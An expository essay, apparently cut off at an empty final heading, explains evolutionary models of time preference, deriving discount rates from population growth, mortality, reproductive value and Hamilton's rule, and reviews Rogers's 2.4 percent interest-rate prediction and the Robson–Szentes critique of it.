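# How natural selection sets time preference: the evolutionary models and what they imply for AI agents

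## What a discount rate is and how selection can act on it

Time preference is the extent to which someone values a benefit more for coming sooner. Most people would rather have a hundred dollars today than a hundred dollars next year. The Scottish economist John Rae began the study of such choices in 1834, and he and his successors explained them by psychological factors: self-restraint, concern for one's heirs, the uncertainty of life, and the appeal of immediate pleasure. In 1937 Paul Samuelson combined all of these motives into one number, the discount rate, which left economic theory with little basis for predicting how large that number should be.

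From about 1990, a few economists and anthropologists tried to derive the discount rate from biology. They reasoned that patience affects how many descendants a creature leaves, so natural selection should have pushed patience towards a particular level, and it should be possible to work out that level from birth and death rates. The argument applies to anything that reproduces with inherited differences, which might include AI agents that people copy.

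### Rates, factors and trade-offs

Suppose a woman is exactly indifferent between 100 apples today and 105 apples a year from now. Her discount rate, the rate at which value falls with delay, is 5 percent a year. Her discount factor, the fraction of value left after one year of delay, is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Her marginal rate of substitution between the two dates is 1.05, because 1.05 later apples just make up for losing one apple now. These are three ways of writing the same fact. If the rate stays at 5 percent for ten years, the discount factor over the whole stretch falls to 0.61 and the marginal rate of substitution rises to 1.63. ("Marginal" means that the trade concerns one apple more or less, and not the whole harvest.)

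The evolutionary models usually discount value continuously. An agent with rate θ is indifferent between one apple today and e^(θτ) apples after τ years. If it is indifferent between one apple today and 1.05 apples in a year, its annual rate is 5% and its θ is 0.049. The two rates are nearly equal when they are low.

Someone might want 1.05 apples next year in exchange for one today for several reasons. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the economic research, separates these reasons. The later apples may never arrive, or she may not be alive to eat them; Rae thought this was why sailors and soldiers spend so freely. She may also expect to have more apples next year anyway, so an extra one will matter less to her then. And she may simply dislike waiting. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" only for that dislike and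 "time discounting" for all the reasons together.

Her 1.05 could be the product of three factors. A 2 percent chance that the apples never come contributes 1/0.98, or 1.020. If she expects to be 2 percent richer in apples, and the value of an extra apple falls in proportion, that contributes another 1.020. A 1 percent dislike of delay contributes 1.010. Multiplied together, these give 1.051. Someone who observes only her choices can infer the product but not the separate factors.

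Evolutionary writers divide up the discount rate differently. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, include the risk of dying in the "pure" rate of time preference. In their simplest case, a population of constant size, the pure rate consists entirely of that risk. A creature with no dislike of waiting would still count as impatient under this definition. Anyone comparing a rate from biology with one from economics first has to check what each includes.

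### Constant rates and changes of mind

Samuelson's formula, known as exponential discounting, multiplies value by the same factor for every period of delay. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but the formula was simple and remained in use.

Under exponential discounting, delaying two rewards by the same amount of time doesn't change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will also prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 now. Many people, however, prefer the $110 in the first choice and the $100 in the second. Discounting the near future at a higher rate than the distant future is called present bias. It can lead to a preference reversal, in which someone favours the larger, later reward from afar and the smaller, sooner one when it is close.

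One formula with this shape divides the value of a reward by 1 + αt, where t is the delay. If α is 0.2 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are pushed back by thirty days, they are worth 14.3 and 15.3, so the person plans to wait the extra day for the $110.

Frederick and colleagues point out that experimenters mostly record both preferences at one sitting. The inference that the same person would actually switch once the month has passed holds only if the discounting rule stays the same in the meantime. The rate must also depend on the delay between the choice and the reward, because a rate that changes only with a person's age doesn't alter how they rank two dated rewards.

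### Fitness as a growth rate

Selection can act on patience only if individuals differ in it, offspring resemble their parents in it, and the difference affects how many descendants an individual leaves. In people, evidence on the resemblance comes largely from twin studies. The effect on reproduction is easier to accept when we consider choices that don't involve money. Rogers observes in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that every animal that builds a nest or digs a burrow gives up something now for a reward later.

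Fitness in these models is the long-run growth rate of a heritable type, meaning the rate at which its carriers multiply once their mix of ages is stable. The geneticist Ronald Fisher called it the Malthusian parameter. A count of lifetime offspring is less suitable for studying time preference because it ignores when the offspring arrive.

Small differences in this rate are enough for selection to act on. For example, a population might start with 999 individuals of a type that just replaces itself each period and one individual of a type that multiplies by 1.01.

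| Periods elapsed | Number of the faster type | Its share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 145 | 12.7% |
| 750 | 1,742 | 63.6% |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | 95.4% |

The two types are equal in number after about 694 periods, though the slower type still has 999 members. The result does not require unlimited population growth. If hunger or disease cuts both types by the same proportion, their shares do not change, so the ratio of 1.01 to 1.00 decides the outcome even when the total population is constant. If each period is one human generation of about thirty years, 694 periods take about 21,000 years, which is short compared with the 1.8 million years that Robson and Robalino allow for human evolutionary history. The calculation leaves out chance. A lone carrier can die childless whatever its type's growth rate, so the calculation is most reliable for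 a variant that is already established in the population.

### Equating two trade-offs

The economic models derive preferences from growth rates in one step, which Rogers credits to the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart. If an animal can lose one unit of food this season and gain 1.25 units next season without changing its type's growth rate, Rogers calls 1.25 the marginal rate of substitution in fitness. This rate depends on the animal's biology and surroundings, not on its preferences.

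Types may differ in how many later units they value the same as one unit now. A type that is indifferent at 1.10 will accept 1.15 later units for one now, which lowers its growth rate because it needs 1.25 to break even. A type that is indifferent at 1.50 will turn down 1.40, a trade that would have raised its growth rate. Only the type that is indifferent at 1.25 makes neither mistake, and once it is common, no rare variant with a different preference can outgrow it. At this evolutionary equilibrium, the trade-off that leaves fitness unchanged equals the trade-off that leaves the agent indifferent, so anyone who can calculate the first from demographic data can predict the second.

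The models differ on where a figure like 1.25 comes from. Robson and Robalino group all lifetime birth schedules that give the same growth rate into an "evolutionary indifference surface", whose slope gives the trade-off. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, use reproductive value, the expected contribution of an individual of a given age to the future population. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, conclude that selection produces agents who maximise a discounted sum of expected utility, as long as the risks are independent across individuals.

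Rogers's theory of evolved preferences is also a theory of interest, because people in a market borrow and lend until their own trade-off matches the interest rate. The theory does not require credit markets in prehistory, since the tastes could have formed long before lending began. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, reject the interest rate Rogers arrived at but accept his basic idea about deriving the utility function. Their agreement gives the method some support, but less than it might, because the literature is small and Arthur Robson is an author of much of it.

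The step assumes that animals faced trades of this kind. If no animal ever met an offer between 1.10 and 1.25, the two tastes would lead to the same behaviour, and selection could not favour one over the other. The assumption may not hold for human foragers, who had to eat most of their food at once or let it spoil. Robson and Robalino reply that adults in such societies give large amounts of food to the young, which shifts consumption between ages, and that privately owned goods such as bows and arrows allowed small trades over time. The reply seems adequate for long delays within a family or band, but weaker for choices that one person makes alone.

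The step also assumes that selection had time to finish. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, a critique of Robson's related work on the origin of utility, Vromen recalls an old dispute over whether evolutionary processes reach the outcomes that economic theory predicts, or do so only under conditions that are rare in the real world. He sets this dispute aside for the sake of argument. His main complaint is that Robson ignores relevant ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary research, but he also objects that Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced the problems in his models. That lack of evidence matters less for time preference than for the gambling problems Vromen discusses, because our ancestors certainly gave birth, aged and died. The rates at which they did so are less certain, and Rogers had to use rates from places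 such as nineteenth-century Utah and Taiwan in 1906.

### Behaving as if

The claim is that an animal at equilibrium behaves as if it were maximising a discounted sum. The animal doesn't have to know its growth rate or calculate anything. Robson and Robalino distinguish utility as an analyst's shorthand for a pattern of choices from utility as measurable brain activity that drives those choices. They believe in the second, but the growth-rate argument requires only the first.

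Simple habits can produce nearly optimal choices even when the optimum is hard to calculate. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown odds of a reward. The best strategy is to accept a lower return for a while to learn which option is better, but the exact solution is often very complex. The birds gave up immediate return for information and came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum. Robson also describes a card game in which healthy people began to draw from the profitable decks before they could say why. Neither experiment measured a discount rate, but they make it credible that good choices over time can come without calculation.

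Robson and Robalino use a small example to show why selection can favor an inborn preference over learning from results. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each once, keeps the one that gave more offspring and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on the worse option a third of the time. It then averages 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for a type born preferring A. This gap of 7 percent per generation is far wider than the 1 percent in the table above. Learning should do worse still where results take decades to appear, as with saving or raising children.

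### The objection from culture

However, people also pick up thrift or extravagance from parents, neighbours, schools and religions, without having to learn from their own results. If patience comes mostly from upbringing, a model of genes and birth rates may describe the wrong process.

Rogers accepts part of this. He answers that natural selection also shaped the capacity for culture, so people tend to learn what selection would have favoured anyway. He does not claim that this is fully right, and he concedes that his model will predict less well where cultural transmission matters, though he adds that the loss of accuracy may be small.

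Whether it is small depends on whom people copy. If children learn their patience from their parents, the calculation with the two types works much as before, because it requires only that patience be inherited, whether or not through genes. If they copy celebrities or whoever is richest, a habit can spread even though people who have it have fewer children than everyone else, and patience is then no longer linked to fitness. Rogers's reply does not rule this out. Brown and Richerson (2014), reviewing the evolutionary study of human behaviour, find that its main schools disagree about how much maladaptive behaviour to expect in modern conditions.

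Differences in patience between societies do not settle whether natural selection shaped time preference. Robson and Robalino show that where conditions change and individuals can tell, a type that adjusts its discount rate to the conditions outgrows any type with a fixed one, so selection need not give everyone the same rate. They cite survey data from 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which Sweden ranks among the most patient and Egypt among the impatient. They also cite later work on the same data, which found that populations whose ancestors separated earlier differ more in their economic preferences. Those populations have had longer to diverge in both genes and customs, so the pattern fits either a genetic or a cultural explanation.

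## Discounting at the rate of population growth plus mortality

As an illustration, the last section used an animal that broke even when it traded one unit of food for 1.25 units a season later. To derive a real figure, we need to know how much a later birth adds to a type's growth compared with an earlier one. Ronald Fisher, who named the Malthusian parameter, had worked out most of the necessary mathematics by 1930.

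### Births as repayments on a loan

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), Fisher compared a growing population to money earning compound interest. He treated a birth as the loan of one life, which the child repays later by having children. The population's growth rate is the interest rate at which the expected repayments are worth the one life lent.

Suppose a newborn boy can expect to have 1.5 sons, all born when he is thirty. If we count only males, one life becomes 1.5 lives after thirty years, which is equivalent to an interest rate of 1.35 percent a year. If the sons are born when he is twenty-five, the rate rises to 1.62 percent, because the same number of sons can start families of their own five years sooner.

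Fisher (1927), in *The Actuarial Treatment of Official Birth Records*, had already used the comparison with compound interest, which he credited to Malthus. He also considered groups that were dying out, for which the interest rate is negative. If two occupations both halve their numbers each generation, the one with shorter generations disappears faster, so sons born early should count for less than sons born late.

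Collins (2013), in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, quotes the loan passage and notes that it came more than fifty years before the economists' arguments. But Fisher was calculating a growth rate in that passage and made no claim about what people prefer. He did compare population growth with interest on money, and observed that population grew more slowly even in thinly settled countries. His rough estimate for Australia in 1911 was less than 1 percent a year.

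### Reproductive value

Fisher used the same method to put a value on individuals of different ages. An individual's reproductive value counts births at the present age in full and reduces each later birth for two reasons: the parent may die first, and the population will have grown in the meantime. If the chance of surviving each period is the same at every age, the value of an individual of age 1 is

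v₁ = x₁ + x₂(S/φ) + x₃(S/φ)² + …

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the expected births at ages 1, 2 and 3, S is the chance of surviving one period, and φ is the factor by which the population multiplies each period. The value at age 2 is the same kind of sum, starting from x₂.

Fisher expected a man's reproductive value to rise through childhood as he survived the dangers of early life, peak at about twenty, and fall to zero when he could no longer have children. A shipload of adolescent emigrants would therefore leave more descendants than a shipload of elderly ones.

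Fisher (1930), in *Mortality amongst Plants and Its Bearing on Natural Selection*, used reproductive value to correct the botanist E. J. Salisbury, who had argued that natural selection acts almost entirely on young plants because most deaths occur among them. In a population of constant size, if one seed in a thousand survives to a certain stage before reproduction begins, a plant at that stage has the reproductive value of a thousand seeds. Killing it changes the make-up of the species as much as destroying a thousand seeds would.

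Robson and colleagues show that an individual does best for its type by choosing, at every age, whatever maximizes its current reproductive value. That value is its births now plus S/φ times its value at the next age. For example, if the population is constant and an animal will have a reproductive value of 2 next season, raising its chance of survival by 0.1 is worth 0.2 births now, so it should give up 0.1 births for that extra safety but not 0.3.

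### Deriving the discount rate

Robson and Samuelson derive a discount rate from these ingredients. In their simplest model, individuals reproduce asexually, and offspring inherit their parent's schedule of births. Everyone, newborns included, has the same chance S of surviving to the next period. Deaths are independent and the population is very large, so the fraction that survives each period is effectively S. The model leaves out individuals past their last fertile age, because their survival increases the population's size but not its growth rate.

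Whatever mix of ages the population starts with, it settles into a fixed mix in which every age group multiplies by φ each period. A theorem about matrices guarantees this as long as individuals can reproduce at two adjacent ages. (If they reproduced only at age 2, those born in even and odd periods would form separate populations that never mixed.)

Once the mix of ages is steady, each age group grows by a factor of φ per period. The individuals now aged 2 are the survivors of last period's age-1 group, which was smaller than today's by a factor of φ. A share S of that group survived, so there are S/φ individuals of age 2 for every one of age 1. Robson and Samuelson write capital Φ for φ/S, so for every individual of age 1 there are 1/Φ of age 2 and 1/Φ² of age 3.

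Next period's age-1 group consists of this period's surviving newborns. For each individual now aged 1, the whole population produces x₁ + x₂/Φ + x₃/Φ² + … newborns, and a share S of them survive. This number must equal φ, because the age-1 group multiplies by φ like every other. Dividing both sides by S gives

Φ = x₁ + x₂/Φ + x₃/Φ² + …

The right-hand side is v₁, the reproductive value at age 1. A newborn must survive one period to reach that age, so its value is v₁/Φ, which equals one. This is Fisher's condition that the expected repayments be worth exactly the one life lent.

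The equation also gives the trade-off between early and late births. If an individual has one birth fewer at some age and Φ births more at the next age, the right-hand side does not change, and neither does the growth rate. The marginal rate of substitution between births at successive ages is therefore Φ. By the argument of the last section, selection should produce individuals who are indifferent at the same rate. Their discount rate is

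ln Φ = ln φ + (−ln S)

The first term is the population's growth rate and the second is the death rate.

An individual who delays a birth falls behind the rest of the population because she may die while waiting and because the others multiply in the meantime. Economists had long accepted the first reason, which Robson and colleagues trace to the economist Irving Fisher's work of 1930. They credit the second to the biological approach.

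The model produces exponential discounting because Φ is the same between any two adjacent ages. Φ is constant partly because the model assumes the same death rate at every age. If the death rate varies with age, only the growth term stays constant. The model also assumes that deaths are independent. Disasters that kill many people at once can push the discount rate above the sum of growth and mortality.

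### Two births now or four later

Suppose one type has two births at age 1 and none later, so the equation gives Φ = 2. A second type has no births at age 1 and four at age 2, so Φ = 4/Φ, which also gives Φ = 2. A third type has one birth at age 1 and two at age 2, and Φ is again 2, because 2 = 1 + 2/2. All three types grow at the same rate, so births delayed by one period must double in number to keep growth unchanged. Robson and Robalino reproduce a diagram from Samuelson and Robson's *The Evolution of Intertemporal Preferences* (2007) that extends the pattern to eight births at age 3.

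A type that had three births at age 2 instead of two at age 1 would have a Φ of only 1.73. Its numbers relative to the others would fall by 13 percent each period, and after ten periods they would be less than a quarter of what they were.

None of this required a figure for survival. Once we choose one, we can divide the discount rate into its two parts:

| Chance of surviving each period | Population multiplies by | Growth rate | Death rate | Discount rate |
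|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

All of the discounting comes from mortality if half of all individuals survive each period, which keeps the population constant, and from growth if everyone survives, which doubles the population each period.

Individuals in a population may face different options, because some find more food than others. Robson and Samuelson allow for this by giving each newborn its own random set of possible birth schedules. If these sets are drawn independently, everyone should still discount by the same Φ, which depends on averages across the whole population, so a lucky individual should be exactly as patient as an unlucky one.

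### When the death rate changes

Robson and Samuelson find that a change in the death rate has no effect on the discount rate, because the growth rate changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. This explains the last column of the table, which may seem odd if you expect people to care less about the future when life becomes more dangerous.

Higher mortality makes a mother less likely to live long enough to have a child next period, but it also makes a child born now less likely to survive until then. It reduces the value of both births by the same proportion, so the trade-off between them does not change. Φ is the factor by which the population would multiply if nobody died, and it depends only on the schedule of births.

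This holds only if the danger rises equally at every age and births stay the same. Robson and Robalino allow survival to vary with age. The trade-off between births at two successive ages is then φ divided by the chance of surviving from the first age to the second. For the type with one birth at age 1 and two at age 2, survival of one half at every age makes one early birth worth two later ones. If only adult survival falls to one quarter, the population shrinks to 0.81 of its size each period and the trade-off rises to 3.24. If only newborn survival falls to one quarter, the population shrinks to 0.64 each period and the trade-off drops to 1.28. Higher adult mortality therefore makes the type less patient, while higher newborn mortality makes it more patient. If both survival rates fall to one quarter, the trade-off is still 2.

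Wilson and Daly reported that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier. Robson and Samuelson cite this as consistent with the higher discount rates that such mortality may induce, but their simplest model does not predict this pattern if the extra deaths fall equally on all ages. The pattern would make sense if the extra deaths fell mainly on adults, or if the women were responding to something else about their neighbourhoods.

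### Limits on population size

No population can grow forever, but Robson and Samuelson say that a limit on numbers would not affect their analysis, as long as S is the survival rate at which the population stops growing. Robson and colleagues describe how growth could stop, with survival falling as the population becomes more crowded, until φ is exactly 1.

In the two-age example, survival is certain at first and the population doubles each period. Crowding gradually lowers survival to one half, and growth stops. The discount rate stays at 0.693 as it shifts from consisting entirely of growth to consisting entirely of mortality.

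The outcome is different if adults always survive and crowding kills only newborns, as it might among Salisbury's seedlings. The type with one birth at age 1 and two at age 2 stops growing when a third of its newborns survive. The population is then constant and no adult dies between ages 1 and 2, so one early birth is worth one later birth, and the discount rate falls from 0.693 to zero. Crowding that reduced everyone's births to a third would have the same effect. Robson and Samuelson's remark is therefore correct for their model, in which crowding kills all ages equally, but it does not apply to every kind of limit.

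In all of these cases, once the population is constant, the discount rate between two fertile ages equals the adult death rate between them. Mortality can therefore matter a great deal when we compare constant populations, even though a uniform change in mortality has no effect when births stay the same. If two populations are constant, the one with more deaths must also have more births. Robson and Robalino work this out for a population with three adult ages, equal births at each age and equal survival throughout. When survival is 0.8, each individual needs 0.51 births at each age to keep the population constant, and the trade-off is 1.25. When survival is 0.5, each needs 1.14 births at each age, and the trade-off is 2.

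They suggest that countries whose ancestral populations had high mortality and high fertility might be less patient today. Testing this would require birth and death rates for the distant past. Average human population growth over evolutionary history must have been very close to zero, so the model predicts a discount rate about equal to adult mortality. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of hunter-gatherer mortality that run from 1 percent a year at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty, lower than many measured rates of time preference.

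Comparisons between species offer some looser support. Robson and colleagues note that birds are less likely to be killed by predators than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size, and that birds live longer and put more effort into raising their young. Both traits give up something now for a later return, as expected of animals with low adult mortality. However, birds and mammals differ in many other ways, and nobody measured a discount rate in this comparison.

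### From births to food

So far, the discount rate applies to births, but people mostly make choices about food, money and other goods. Robson and Samuelson argue that selection gave us tastes for such goods because the goods used to affect reproduction. To get a discount rate for food, we have to know how births depend on food.

Each extra meal usually adds less to a mother's births than the one before. Robson and colleagues give an example in which a mother divides 10 units of food between two ages. Her births at each age equal the square root of (0.08 × the food she eats at that age). All newborns reach age 1, and she has an even chance of surviving from age 1 to age 2.

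Her type grows fastest if she eats 8 units at age 1 and 2 units at age 2. She then has 0.8 births at age 1 and, if she survives, 0.4 at age 2, which keeps the population constant. If she split the food evenly, the population would shrink by about 4 percent each period. If she ate everything at age 1, it would shrink by about 11 percent.

At the best division of food between the two ages, one birth at age 1 is worth two at age 2, but a unit of food is worth the same at either age. She is hungrier at age 2, so an extra unit of food then produces twice as many births as it would at age 1, which exactly offsets the discounting. Someone who studied her choices about food would conclude that she did not discount the future.

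In general, the trade-off in food is Φ times the births an extra unit of food adds now, divided by the births it would add later. It equals Φ when an extra unit adds the same number of births at both ages. Robson and Robalino show how sharing could bring this about in a band of hunter-gatherers. With a constant population and survival of one half, there are twice as many people of age 1 as of age 2, so if each younger person gives up one unit of food, each older person can have two. Food can then be exchanged between ages at the same rate as births. If food also turns into births in the same way at every age, the best arrangement is for everyone to eat the same amount, and each person's discount rate for food then equals their discount rate for births.

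Both examples assume that births at a given age depend only on food eaten at that age. Robson and Samuelson acknowledge that moving from births to consumption is more complicated when births also depend on food eaten earlier. A girl of ten has no births to bring forward or put off, but what she eats at ten may affect how many children she has at twenty-five. Deriving her discount rate for food from the model therefore requires an account of how childhood meals affect later births.

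## Giving to children: relatedness and the 2 percent prediction

The trade-offs so far have concerned one individual's own food and births, but people also save for their children. Robson and Szentes cite evidence that most saving in the United States benefits the savers' descendants rather than paying for the savers' own later consumption. A woman of fifty cannot have more children, as Rogers points out, but what she saves may help her daughter have some. How much patience selection should give her depends on how much a benefit to her daughter is worth compared with the same benefit to herself.

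### Hamilton's rule

According to Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, is greater than the loss to the helper. Relatedness is the chance that the relative carries a copy of a rare gene found in the helper. It is one half for a child of two parents, one quarter for a grandchild, and one for the helper herself. If giving food to her daughter reduces a mother's expected future births by 0.1, selection favours the gift only if it increases the daughter's by more than 0.2.

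To see where the half comes from, imagine a rare gene that makes mothers give their children slightly more food. A mother with this gene has two children, and on average one of them inherits it. She can't tell which children have the gene, so she divides the extra food equally. On average, half of it therefore goes to children without the gene and does nothing to spread it.

The factor of one half still matters when a gene is so common that both children carry it, even in a population where everyone is genetically identical. This is because an evolutionary equilibrium has to hold up against rare variants. A new variant that makes its carriers give a little more or less than everyone else starts out rare, and only half of their children inherit it. Rogers notes that the theory covers genes that are either rare or nearly universal, and that no equivalent exists for those in between.

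### Rogers's derivation

Hamilton's rule in this form leaves out age and delay. Rogers adds both. He assumes that food affects people's chances of survival and leaves their fertility alone. An improvement in someone's survival is worth more if she has many births ahead of her, so he multiplies it by her reproductive value. If the benefit comes later, he also reduces it for population growth. The marginal rate of substitution between the donor's survival now and the recipient's survival after τ years is

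(donor's reproductive value ÷ recipient's reproductive value) × e^(ρτ) ÷ r

where ρ is the population's growth rate and r is relatedness. This figure can be below one. Suppose that the population is constant and an ageing mother has a reproductive value of 0.2, while her daughter's will be 1.5 when the benefit arrives. The mother should give up one unit of survival for as little as 0.27 units for her daughter. Rogers expects most adults to prefer earlier benefits, but he makes an exception for old parents giving to children in their prime.

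To get an interest rate, Rogers considers a same-age transfer, in which a mother gives up food now and her daughter receives the return when she reaches the mother's present age. Because the two women are affected at the same age, their reproductive values are equal and cancel out of the formula. He also assumes that living standards stay the same from one generation to the next, so the daughter will be as well fed at that age as her mother is now, and an extra meal will help her as much as it would help her mother now.

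Only relatedness and population growth remain. If T is the generation time, the mother should be indifferent between one unit of food for herself now and 2e^(ρT) units for her daughter T years later. In a market, one unit saved at an interest rate i grows to e^(iT) units, and at equilibrium the two amounts are equal:

e^(iT) = 2e^(ρT), so i = ln 2/T + ρ

The average mother in Taiwan in 1906 was 28.9 years old when her children were born. With no population growth, i is (ln 2)/28.9, or 2.4 percent a year, the rate at which savings double once per generation. Population growth of half a percent a year would raise it to 2.9 percent. Saving for grandchildren gives the same rate, because relatedness falls to a quarter while the delay doubles to 57.8 years, and (ln 4)/57.8 is also 0.024. If children were exact copies of their parents, relatedness would be one and the first term would disappear.

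Rogers considers 2.4 percent in "reasonable agreement with observation". He also expects the rate to stay about the same when population growth changes, because relatedness is fixed, generation time changes little, and the relevant ρ is the average over the long period in which human tastes evolved. The recent surge in population should therefore have had almost no effect on interest rates.

Rogers gives a Malthusian explanation, which he credits to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, for why the return on investment would settle at the level that people's tastes require. If resources invested in children more than doubled each generation, parents could support larger families. As the population grew, the return would fall until the invested resources only doubled each generation.

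Rogers was aware of some gaps in his equation. It assumes that the mother makes a gift of this kind, though he concedes that she may not want to. It also assumes that there will be someone to receive the gift and that she knows in advance who it will be. In a longer version of the model, each benefit goes to the mother or to a living relative, whichever gives it the greatest discounted value. The rates then vary with age, but for delays of more than fifty years they are again about 2 percent.

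### Mothers of twenty and thirty

One objection from Robson and Szentes, who call Rogers's article a "keystone paper," is that his formula implies different interest rates for mothers of different ages, even though they face the same rate in the same economy. A newborn girl takes twenty years to reach the age of a twenty-year-old mother and thirty years to reach that of a thirty-year-old. Both mothers need savings to double in that time for the gift to be worthwhile, so the younger needs a return of 3.5 percent a year and the older 2.3 percent.

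The table shows what happens if the market rate is 2.8 percent, at which savings double in twenty-five years. The population is constant, and each mother is considering a gift to a newborn daughter.

| Mother's age | Rate she needs | What one unit becomes by the time her daughter is that age | What the return is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5% | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 2.8% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
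| 30 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 1.7% | 3.03 | 1.52 |

Rogers's equation describes only the position of the 25-year-old mother. A 20-year-old mother loses by giving anything, and a mother aged 30 or 40 gains by giving more.

In most economic problems, people's own choices would remove such a mismatch. As a mother of thirty gave away more food, she would get hungrier, until giving more was no longer worthwhile. But Rogers assumes that mother and daughter are equally well off at the same age. If the daughter also gives food away at thirty, she will be just as hungry as her mother was, so an extra meal is equally useful to both, however large the gift. The best gift is then either the smallest or the largest possible, which economists call a corner solution. Robson and Szentes conclude that most same-age transfers must be at a corner, where the choice does not reveal the interest rate.

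The 2.4 percent figure might be defensible as an average over mothers of different ages. Rogers's longer version comes closer to such an average because it allows mothers to give birth at many ages. However, it still assumes that extra food helps every possible recipient equally, and it still uses Fisher's reproductive value, which Robson and Szentes also reject.

### Rich and poor children

Fisher's measure counts a person's expected births, discounted for mortality and population growth, and treats all newborns as equally valuable. But if parents give unequally to their children, the children who receive more are more likely to survive, so their births are worth more.

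Robson and Szentes use an example to show what difference this makes. Everyone survives to age 1, and nobody lives past age 3. At each of the three ages, people pair off with someone of the same age, and each couple has two children. Only people of age 2 have food, one unit each. They can eat it, which improves their own chances of reaching age 3, or give some of it to their newborns. The newborns save what they get for one period, during which it multiplies by an interest factor R. They eat it at age 1, which improves their chances of reaching age 2. Children born to parents of age 1 or 3 get nothing.

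Robson and Szentes don't assume a specific formula for how food affects survival, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a one-year-old who eats c units reaches age 2 with probability 0.1125 + 0.45√c, that a two-year-old who eats c units reaches age 3 with probability 0.8√c, and that R is 2.25. At the evolutionary equilibrium, two-year-olds give away 36 percent of their food. Giving lowers their chance of reaching age 3 from 80 to 64 percent and raises their children's chance of reaching age 2 from 11 to 52 percent. The population multiplies by 1.2 each period, compared with about 1.16 if nobody gave anything.

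The value of a newborn now depends on her mother's age. If a two-year-old is worth 1, a newborn with a two-year-old mother is worth 0.75 and any other newborn is worth 0.47. A three-year-old is also worth 0.47, because she has only one birth ahead of her (counting half of the couple's two children) and no food to give that child. Fisher's measure counts this birth the same as any other, which gives a three-year-old a value of 0.65.

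A parent guided by Fisher's measure would therefore overrate her own survival to age 3. She would keep too much food and give away about 24 percent instead of 36. Robson and Szentes prove that the error always goes in this direction in their example. The correct measure is each type's share of the population in the distant future, which reflects what the children receive.

### Why the same-age transfer disappears

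In the example, saving is at its equilibrium level when

R = 2 × (P₂′ × P₁(0)) ÷ (P₁′ × (g − 1))

Here P₂′ is how much an extra unit of food raises a two-year-old's chance of survival, and P₁′ is the same for a one-year-old who received a gift. P₁(0) is the chance that a one-year-old with no food survives, and g is the factor by which the population multiplies each period. With the numbers above, the formula gives 2 × (0.5 × 0.1125) ÷ (0.25 × 0.2), or 2.25.

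The 2 comes from Hamilton's rule, as in Rogers's equation. But Rogers's interest factor over one period would be 2g, or 2.4, and the other terms here depend on how food affects survival. Suppose that food helps one-year-olds one and a half times as much, so that 0.45 becomes 0.675, and that savings do not grow, so that R is 1. Parents still give 36 percent of their food, and the population still multiplies by 1.2. Relatedness and population growth are unchanged, so Rogers's formula still gives 2.4, but the actual interest factor falls from 2.25 to 1.

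In all of these gifts, the mother gives at age 2 and the child eats at age 1, so none is a same-age transfer. Robson and Szentes therefore also let a two-year-old who gave birth at age 1 save food for her one-year-old children to eat next period, when they will be two. Many of them will die before then, but a market transfers the savings of those who die to those who live, so the average return is still R.

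With R at 2.25, one unit put aside becomes 2.25 units on average. Half of this, 1.125 units, goes to children who carry the mother's gene. Population growth reduces its value by a factor of 1.2, to 0.94. Everyone aged 2 has the same amount to eat, so a unit of food does as much for the mother as for the child. She would give up 1 to gain 0.94, so the best same-age transfer is zero. In general, a unit put aside is worth R/(2g) to her, so she makes no same-age transfer when R is below 2g. She still gives 36 percent of her food to her newborns, because hungry one-year-olds gain so much from it.

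The population in the illustration grows by 20 percent each period, but early human populations barely grew. Robson and Szentes deal with this by reducing everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion until the population is constant, which leaves parents' choices unchanged. The factor by which savings themselves grow falls from 2.25 to 1.875 in one case and from 1 to 0.83 in the other. Rogers's formula now gives 2 in both. In the second case, parents still save more than a third of their food for their children, even though a sixth of any stored food is lost each period.

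Rogers's Malthusian mechanism can bring the economy to a steady state without bringing the interest rate to ln 2/T. A defender of Rogers could reply that if nobody made same-age transfers, savings would be scarce, and the interest rate should rise until someone did. Robson and Szentes answer that savings need not be scarce, because parents may be saving for other reasons. In their example, gifts to newborns account for all of the saving and determine its return. They also consider an economy in which returns fall as total savings rise. There, the population adjusts until the interest factor returns to its earlier level, and same-age transfers are still zero.

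The example's restrictions on parents might make the result look contrived. Robson and Szentes also analysed a version in which people can give food to any living relative and save as much as they like, but cannot borrow. In this version, two-year-olds save for the babies they will have at age 3 and give food to their one-year-old children, who eat it at once. Several combinations of giving and saving would amount to a same-age transfer, but people use none of them at equilibrium.

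A smaller problem is that Rogers does not allow for the chance that a daughter will die before she receives her gift. Suppose that 60 percent of newborn girls survive to age 28.9 and that savings are lost when a girl dies. A unit reserved for a daughter is then worth 0.3 to her mother instead of 0.5, and the rate of return the mother needs rises from 2.4 to 4.2 percent. If survivors share the savings of those who die, the investments need to earn only 2.4 percent, but the survivors receive 4.2 percent. Anyone comparing the prediction with a market rate would have to know whether that rate is more like the return on the investments or the return to survivors.

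### What survives of Rogers's approach

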